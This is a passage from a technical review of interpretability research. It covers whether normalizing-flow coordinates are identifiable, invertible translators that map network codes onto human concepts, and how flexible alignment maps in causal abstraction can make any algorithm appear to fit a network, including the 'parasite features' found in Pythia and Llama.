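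Perpendicular directions are therefore not enough to identify the factors. For example, one can describe a ball's position on a field by its distances along and across the field, or by its distance and angle from one point, and both descriptions have perpendicular directions everywhere. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable if they are also independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. A second theorem allows the factors to depend on each other, as long as every combination of their values is possible. On a rectangular field, this second condition favours the distances along and across, because the ball's possible distances from a point depend on the angle. Both theorems also need technical conditions on how the directions vary from place to place.

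A test of the theory used 720 flows trained on artificial data with three, six or nine known factors. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the factors, while flows with an added penalty for non-perpendicular directions did much better and often came close to perfect recovery. This is direct evidence that a good likelihood is a poor guide to whether the coordinates match the factors. But the artificial data was designed so that the factors had perpendicular effects, and real factors may not. For instance, smiling and aging could both add lines around the mouth, so their effects on the pixels may overlap.

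Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, instead replace the Gaussian with the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|) and has a sharp peak at zero. With two independent Laplace coordinates, the density has a crease along each axis. Rotating the code by 45 degrees moves the creases to the diagonals, which changes the distribution. A more elaborate map could restore the creases, but it would need kinks of its own. They prove that if the map is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, it can only reorder the coordinates, reverse their signs or shift them.

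On artificial data with 15 or 25 factors, the average correlation between the true factors and the matching coordinates was 0.92 to 0.97 for Laplace factors and 0.42 to 0.51 for Gaussian ones. The flow also had to be smooth. In smaller tests with Laplace factors, correlations were above 0.9 with the smooth tanh function and below 0.3 with a variant of ReLU, which has a kink.

These successes depend on more than the theorem. When the tails of the Laplace distribution were cut off, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.48, even though the factors are still identifiable in theory. Manring and Huang attribute the drop to the flow's ability to approximate a map with kinks very closely when the factors have a limited range.

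They also trained ten flows with different random seeds on the daily returns of 15 companies' shares. With a Laplace distribution, the coordinates of different flows had an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.52 for a Gaussian. So the Laplace distribution made the code much more reproducible on real data, and the standard Gaussian, which most flows use, is a particularly poor choice for reproducibility. However, reproducible coordinates need not correspond to anything an economist would recognize.

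### Attribute directions in Glow

The best-known demonstration that a flow's code has meaning is probably the face editing in *Glow* (2018). According to OpenAI, which developed the model, users can train a flow without labels and then edit attributes such as hair colour. The direction of the edit is the difference between the average code of images with the attribute and the average code of images without it, as in the counterfactual method of Hvilshøj and colleagues. Finding this direction still requires labels, because someone has to sort the images.

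The average difference between the codes of smiling portraits and other portraits doesn't show whether individual coordinates have meaning. If this difference is (1, 0), rotating every code by 45 degrees changes it to (0.707, 0.707). Adding the new difference to a portrait's rotated code, then undoing the rotation and decoding, produces the same picture as adding (1, 0) to the original code. The method works equally well for every rotation, so its success can't be evidence for any particular set of axes.

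### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the coordinates of flows trained on unlabelled images largely correspond to positions in the picture. When the code is laid out as an image, the outlines of the original objects are often visible. In one test, they encoded several kinds of images with a flow trained on celebrity faces, replaced the coordinates for a central 10 × 10 pixel square with random values, and ran the flow backwards. The rest of each picture stayed almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the centre, even in pictures of house numbers. The flow had learned something about faces, but its coordinates were tied to positions rather than to features such as age or expression.

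A coupling block can raise the likelihood by predicting half of the pixels from the other half, subtracting the prediction, and scaling up the remainder. Scaling up increases the Jacobian factor, but it also pushes the code away from the peak of the Gaussian unless the subtraction has first brought the values close to zero. If the typical error is 0.01, the block can multiply the remainder by 100 and still have a typical value of 1, which adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the log likelihood per pixel. With a typical error of 0.5, it can only multiply by 2 and add 0.7.

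Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict a pixel well without representing what the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that, in flows whose blocks alternately change the top and bottom halves of an image, an early block encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. The next block then used that information to predict the top half almost perfectly. This depends on the flow carrying all its information forward, and it worked even on kinds of image absent from the flow's training data.

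These tendencies explain why flows can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. Images with large patches of one colour are easy to predict, whatever they show. The researchers measured how often a flow gives a higher likelihood to a random image of the kind it was trained on than to a random unfamiliar one, which would be 50% by chance. They repeated the test with flows trained on features from EfficientNet, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

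| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Flow on pixels | Flow on classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 6.3% | 99.99% |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 56.0% | 99.99% |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 99.98% |

A flow trained on celebrity faces gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than pictures of faces about 94% of the time. The likelihood was exact, but it was a poor guide to whether a picture showed a face. Flows were much better at recognizing unfamiliar images when they received features from a classifier, a conventional network that may well discard information. A flow explicitly trained to give one unfamiliar dataset a low likelihood also succeeded on that dataset, so flows have the capacity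 to tell such images apart, but ordinary likelihood training doesn't lead them to do it.

### Measuring what each coordinate changes

Galperin and Köthe (2024), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, proposed measures that can detect a rotation even though the likelihood can't. For each coordinate i, they calculate

$$H_i = \tfrac12\,(1+\log 2\pi) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \|J_i(z)\|\big],$$

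where ‖J_i(z)‖ is how far the image moves, per unit, when coordinate i changes slightly. This manifold entropy is high for coordinates that greatly alter the image. Adding it up over all coordinates and subtracting the entropy of the whole distribution gives the manifold total correlation, which is zero only if all the coordinates move the image in perpendicular directions.

In the earlier example, the smile moved the image by 10 units and the lighting moved it by 1 unit, so their entropies differ by log 10, or 2.3. The total correlation is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate moves the image by 7.1 units, so the two entropies become equal. The total correlation rises to 2 log 7.1 − log 10, or about 1.6.

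Galperin and Köthe found a similar pattern in a trained flow. Their artificial data had ten important angles and ten less important radii. With likelihood training alone, all 20 coordinates had nearly equal entropies and no visible correspondence to the true factors. When they added a penalty on total correlation, the flow recovered the factors and ranked them correctly.

Architecture also matters. When both were trained by likelihood on EMNIST digits, a flow similar to Glow had a total correlation of about 1.9, while a wavelet flow, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail by design, had about 0.5. Most of the variation in the wavelet flow was in its coarse coordinates, but the researchers still do not consider the flow fully disentangled.

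They also retrained GIN and questioned its 22 factors. The standard deviations levelled off after about 20 coordinates, as before, but some coordinates with negligible standard deviations still changed the digits in meaningful ways. The manifold entropy declined gradually, with no clear boundary between factors and noise. Coordinates with small standard deviations can matter because a volume-preserving network can stretch one coordinate as long as it shrinks others. If the network stretches a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 tenfold, that coordinate can affect the image as much as an unstretched one with a standard deviation of 1.

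Even a clear cut-off in the entropies might not reveal the number of true factors. Galperin and Köthe added a term to the training objective that rewarded good reconstructions from the first 10, 20 or 100 coordinates, which made the entropies drop sharply after exactly that many. The measures also depend on how far an image moves, so a coordinate can score highly without meaning anything to a person.

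### Whether likelihood and inversion are enough

Dinh and colleagues listed an interpretable latent space among the attractions of Real NVP, a network with exact likelihoods and an exact inverse. Neither property makes the coordinates interpretable, because rotating the code preserves both. The flows that did recover known factors needed labels, a restriction on the map or a carefully chosen distribution.

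Independence can't be what flows lack either, since their coordinates are already independent. Simon and colleagues argue that VAEs often disentangle better than flows because their usual design also encourages perpendicular directions. To test this, they gave VAEs a more flexible way of encoding each image, which no longer encourages perpendicular directions but still encourages independence. On pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18, and so did four others, though by different amounts. The results varied a lot between random seeds, but the scores also fell on a second dataset.

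An exact inverse is still useful for checking what a coordinate does, as Sorrenson and colleagues did with digits, but it shows the effect of a coordinate that mixes several factors just as accurately. If changing one coordinate broadens a smile and dims the light, the viewer still has to work out that two factors are changing and which combination of coordinates would change only one.

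## Translating hidden codes into human concepts with invertible maps

Researchers can also leave an existing network as it is and attach an invertible network to one of its layers. The attached network translates the hidden code into concepts people have chosen, such as the colour of an object, and can translate those concepts back into the code. This avoids the loss of accuracy that often comes with an invertible classifier, and it doesn't rely on a flow's coordinates happening to be meaningful.

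### A translator for an ordinary network

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, built a translator T from affine coupling blocks. It turns a hidden code z into several groups of numbers, called factors:

$$T(z) = (\tilde z_0, \tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_K).$$

For a network that processes coloured digits, z̃₁ might hold the digit, z̃₂ its colour and z̃₀ everything else.

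The map T is a bijection so that an edit to a concept can be carried back to the original code. A researcher can replace the colour factor, apply T⁻¹ to get a new hidden code, and run the rest of the network on it. A probe that predicts colour can't do this, because many codes give the same prediction and the probe doesn't determine which one to use. Translating a code with T and then back with T⁻¹ also leaves it unchanged, so the network performs exactly as before.

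Pairs of images give the factors their meaning. To define colour, for example, the researchers supply pairs of digits that have the same colour but may differ in other ways. If a and b are the two images and F is the factor for the concept they share, the training objective assumes that

$$\tilde z^{\,b}_F \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\sigma\,\tilde z^{\,a}_F,\; 1-\sigma^2\right),$$

where σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.9, if the first image has a value of 2 in the colour factor, the second should have about 1.8. The objective penalizes the squared difference divided by 0.19, so a value of 1.8 costs nothing and a value of −1 costs about 41. The other factors earn nothing for matching. As in a normalizing flow, the objective also pushes all the factors towards independent Gaussians and includes a Jacobian term.

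Nobody can supply pairs for every concept, but a bijection has to keep everything in the code, so the residual factor z̃₀ holds whatever the named concepts leave over. For an autoencoder with a 64-dimensional code, Esser and colleagues estimated that 12 dimensions were needed for the digit and 19 for the colour, leaving 33 for the residual. For a digit classifier with a code of the same size, the split was 22, 11 and 31. Colour took up less of the classifier's code, as one would expect, but about half of each code was still residual.

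Collecting pairs takes work, so they also proposed a way to generate them. A user draws two sketches that differ in one respect, such as round and angular lines, and a style-transfer program redraws the training images in both styles.

In their 2020 experiments, swapping factors between images usually had the intended effect. For example, combining the species factor of one animal photograph with the residual of another produced an image with the first animal's species and the second's direction of gaze. The evidence for these swaps is mostly example pictures. More usefully, the researchers also edited the codes of classifiers. Random changes to the colour factor hardly affected the digit classifier's answers, while changes to the digit factor affected them strongly. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was insensitive to a factor for greyness but sensitive to one for roundness.

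The method also runs without pairs, in which case T is an ordinary flow trained on hidden codes. Trained this way, it improved image generation, but its factors were unnamed and had the same ambiguity as the coordinates of any flow. When the researchers moved faces along a direction for beards, the apparent gender also changed in three of the four examples, because beards and gender are closely related in the data.

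### Putting back what the network discarded

A translator can only work with what the code still contains, and ordinary image classifiers lose a lot. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, the same three researchers added a way to recover the missing information. They first train an autoencoder on the images, which gives each image a second code z̄ that keeps nearly everything. An invertible network t then separates z̄ into the part that the classifier's code z already determines and a remainder v:

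$$v = t(\bar z \mid z), \qquad \bar z = t^{-1}(v \mid z).$$

Training makes v follow the same Gaussian distribution whatever z is, so v should contain only what z lacks. Finally, a translator like T turns z̄ into named concepts.

The variable v supplies the information missing from the classifier's code. The researchers compute v from the photograph if they have it; otherwise they draw v at random and decode it together with the code into a picture. Repeated draws give many pictures that should all produce roughly the same code. Comparing them shows which features the code retains, because those stay constant, while the features the classifier has discarded vary.

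They applied this to FaceNet, a face recognition network, drawing 250 pictures for each of 100 faces. The pictures varied much more for deeper layers, and pose increasingly varied, as it should in a network that identifies people, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. In another test, they swapped one concept at a time and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The average was 1.06 for gender, 1.00 for glasses and between 0.80 and 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smile. They concluded that FaceNet may fail to recognize people who put on glasses. That seems plausible, although the differences are modest and imperfect decoding probably accounts for some of the movement for all six concepts.

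They also tracked a classifier of coloured digits during training. Its code was sensitive to the foreground and background colours at first, and later mainly to the digit. In another example, a barely visible attack made a ResNet-101 classify a Siamese cat as a mountain lion. The researchers combined the attacked codes from different layers with the v of the original photograph and decoded them. The resulting pictures gradually looked more like a mountain lion as the layers got deeper.

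Such pictures look natural partly because the autoencoder and t have learned what natural images look like. Pictures decoded from AlexNet's final output scored only slightly worse on a standard measure of image quality (27.4, where lower is better) than those decoded from a middle layer (23.6). With an earlier method by Dosovitskiy and Brox, the score rose from 25.2 for the middle layer to 352.6 for the final output. The new pictures therefore look good even when the code contains very little, and a viewer has to compare several of them to find out which details came from the code.

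In both methods, the factors get their meaning from the supervision. Invertibility guarantees only that the translation loses no information. If every pair that defines "colour" also shared a background, the colour factor could include the background, and the translation would still be exactly reversible.

### Checking a network against an algorithm

A flexible translator may also find concepts that play no part in the network's normal computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how serious this problem is for causal abstraction, a related way of explaining networks. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a whole algorithm, with intermediate variables, and tests whether the network behaves as if it were following that algorithm.

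One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair does, and then compares the two answers. For the input (A, A, B, C), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no.

An interchange intervention replaces one intermediate variable with its value for another input. If the algorithm processes (A, A, B, C) but takes the value of the left pair's variable from (D, E, F, F), where the left pair doesn't match, then neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes yes.

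The researcher then makes the same swap inside the network. This requires an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden code so that certain numbers stand for the left pair. The researcher translates the codes of both inputs, copies those numbers from the second (the source) into the first (the base), and translates the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{left}},\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

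The network finishes its computation from h′. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match on every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the definition that most experiments use.

Researchers often find φ with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network gives the right answers after swaps. The original method allows φ only to rotate or reflect the code. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function.

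### Why every algorithm fits

They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. The network is injective up to every layer, so different inputs always have different codes.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some code that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
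4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. By the first two assumptions, φ can translate the codes so that each coordinate identifies the input. Suppose the base is input number 12 and the source is number 47. After the swap, one coordinate identifies input 47 and the others identify input 12. No real input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused code. Because the combination identifies both inputs, it determines what the algorithm would output after the same swap. By the third assumption, some code makes the network produce this output. There are infinitely many such codes, so φ⁻¹ can use a different one for every combination and remain invertible.

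This construction requires injectivity. If (A, A, B, C) and (A, D, B, C) had the same code, the algorithm would fail the test, because the left pair matches only in the first input and no function of the code could give the correct value of that variable for both. But when every input has its own code, the code determines the variables of every possible algorithm. Injectivity, which some people hoped would make networks easier to explain, therefore helps any algorithm pass the test.

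The assumption is also realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this remains true through training. Both proofs assume arithmetic without rounding.

The proof requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input, so it doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from examples. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting.

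### Reversible networks as alignment maps

Their experiments suggest that a map can often be learned. They used invertible RevNets for φ and varied the number and width of the layers.

The first network had three layers and solved the task with four objects. With linear maps, accuracy on swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer holds the intermediate variables in a usable form. With RevNets, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex RevNets even reached over 80% on an untrained, randomly initialized network. But accuracy stayed near 50% with all the maps for one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their RevNets, since the network's codes do seem to identify the first object.

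They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With RevNets as alignment maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted, less closely, fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though these models never learn the task.

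These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The RevNet probably solved the task itself. An untrained model's code still contains the names and their order, so the RevNet can learn to work out who should receive the mango and choose a code that makes the model output that name. The RevNet's coupling blocks contain ordinary neural networks, which can compute the algorithm as well as the network under study can.

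Esser and colleagues' translator is also a nonlinear invertible network, but this objection applies to it less directly. Distributed alignment search trains φ to produce the behaviour that researchers then treat as evidence, whereas the translator is trained on pairs of images and is never rewarded for changing the classifier's output. The translator might find a colour factor in a network that ignores colour, but editing that factor should then have little effect, as it did with the digit classifier.

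### The case for and against linear maps

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can't carry out such complicated computations. The results for Pythia give this some support. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training and even before it began, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Alignment with linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and was almost perfect only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps but could not justify it formally. They also noted that a linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

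In a 2026 paper, Saurez and colleagues argue that transformers must store some features linearly because the parts that read them are linear. They also argue from limited capacity. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its code, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. They argue that the most efficient arrangement builds each token's direction from reusable features, and that a word such as "France" should itself point in the direction of the feature it names.

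To test whether features have consistent directions in Llama 3 8B, researchers compared the codes of names with those of descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four sets of classes, including countries and emotions, names aligned better with their own descriptions than with those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads. This is good evidence that many features have consistent directions, but it doesn't rule out features that lack them.

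Other networks store information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. (Atticus Geiger helped develop distributed alignment search and is not the Geiger who reviewed the information bottleneck literature.) The direction of a vector recorded which symbol it was, and its length recorded the symbol's position. If the same symbol appeared in two positions, both vectors lay on the same line, so no rotation could put them in separate coordinates. Researchers have also found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These examples are less of a problem for linear maps, since a rotation can isolate the few dimensions that contain the whole shape. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language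 model in which a variable that affects the output was encoded nonlinearly.

A linear map can fail where a RevNet succeeds, as in the third layer of the small network. In such cases, accuracy on swaps doesn't show whether the network stores the variable nonlinearly or the RevNet computed it.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Even linear maps can create a connection that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with a language model that outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that encodes the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the network.

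Suppose two numbers in the code are g, the unused gender neuron, and n, which makes the model write "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative. A sentence about a man has g = −1 and n = −1. Now take the alignment map

$$\phi(g, n) = (g,\; n - 2g),$$

which is an additive coupling block. It translates the man's code (−1, −1) into (−1, 1). Replacing the first number with a woman's value gives (1, 1), and translating this back gives g = 1 and n = 1 + 2 = 3. The model now writes "are". It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb, but changing g directly would have had no effect. The inverse map changed n as well.

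Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a feature whenever one direction in the code separates the inputs, another direction changes the output, and the separation is large enough compared with the spread of the codes. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

The training objective of Esser and colleagues would discourage the map φ in this example, because it favours independent factors and φ makes the second translated number depend on gender. φ translates the code for a singular sentence about a woman from (1, −1) into (1, −3), and the code for the same sentence about a man into (−1, 1). The objective only partly protects against such maps, because real concepts such as beards and gender can be closely related.

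Parasite features also occur in real models. In Pythia-1b, the researchers used a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on just two dimensions to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule.

The second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might have a variable for carrying the one. Replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but with the slightly more flexible map, changing two dimensions controlled the answer well. Yet removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing two random dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the two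 dimensions don't seem necessary for addition.

A plot of how the output changed across these two dimensions showed that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, the two directions could coincide. Perpendicular directions are a sign of a parasite feature, though they do not define one, and a researcher can check for them without knowing the correct algorithm.

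### Simpler maps and wider tests

Researchers can also treat the complexity of the map as part of the result. In the larger Pythia model, RevNets with one or two layers eventually aligned perfectly, but only after much more training than the eight-layer one needed. The complexity required for alignment is therefore more informative about what the model has learned than the best accuracy any map can reach. Testing the same map on an untrained network also shows how much the map can do by itself. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, a problem researchers also met with probes.

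*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a map fixed in advance rather than a learned one, so the map can't learn the task. The method simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms while keeping certain activations unchanged, and it checks the smaller network with interchange interventions. However, the retained activations may not correspond to anything a person would recognize, which is the problem translators were meant to solve.

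Geiger and colleagues instead accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some invertible map can align with it, because the map lets someone control the network's output. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements any computation. But they think an algorithm implemented in this minimal sense need not explain much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untested inputs or after further training.

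For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces by first judging each pair separately should also manage with pairs of arrows. Testing a map on new examples in the same way can expose one that has memorized its training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, accuracy on swaps was low. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

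This is probably the best of the replies, because it requires the explanation to be useful and doesn't assume in advance how networks store information. But the new data must differ from the training data in relevant ways. The parasite features in Pythia-1b and Llama 3.1 8B also worked on held-out prompts, since a map that joins two unrelated directions joins them for every prompt of the same kind.
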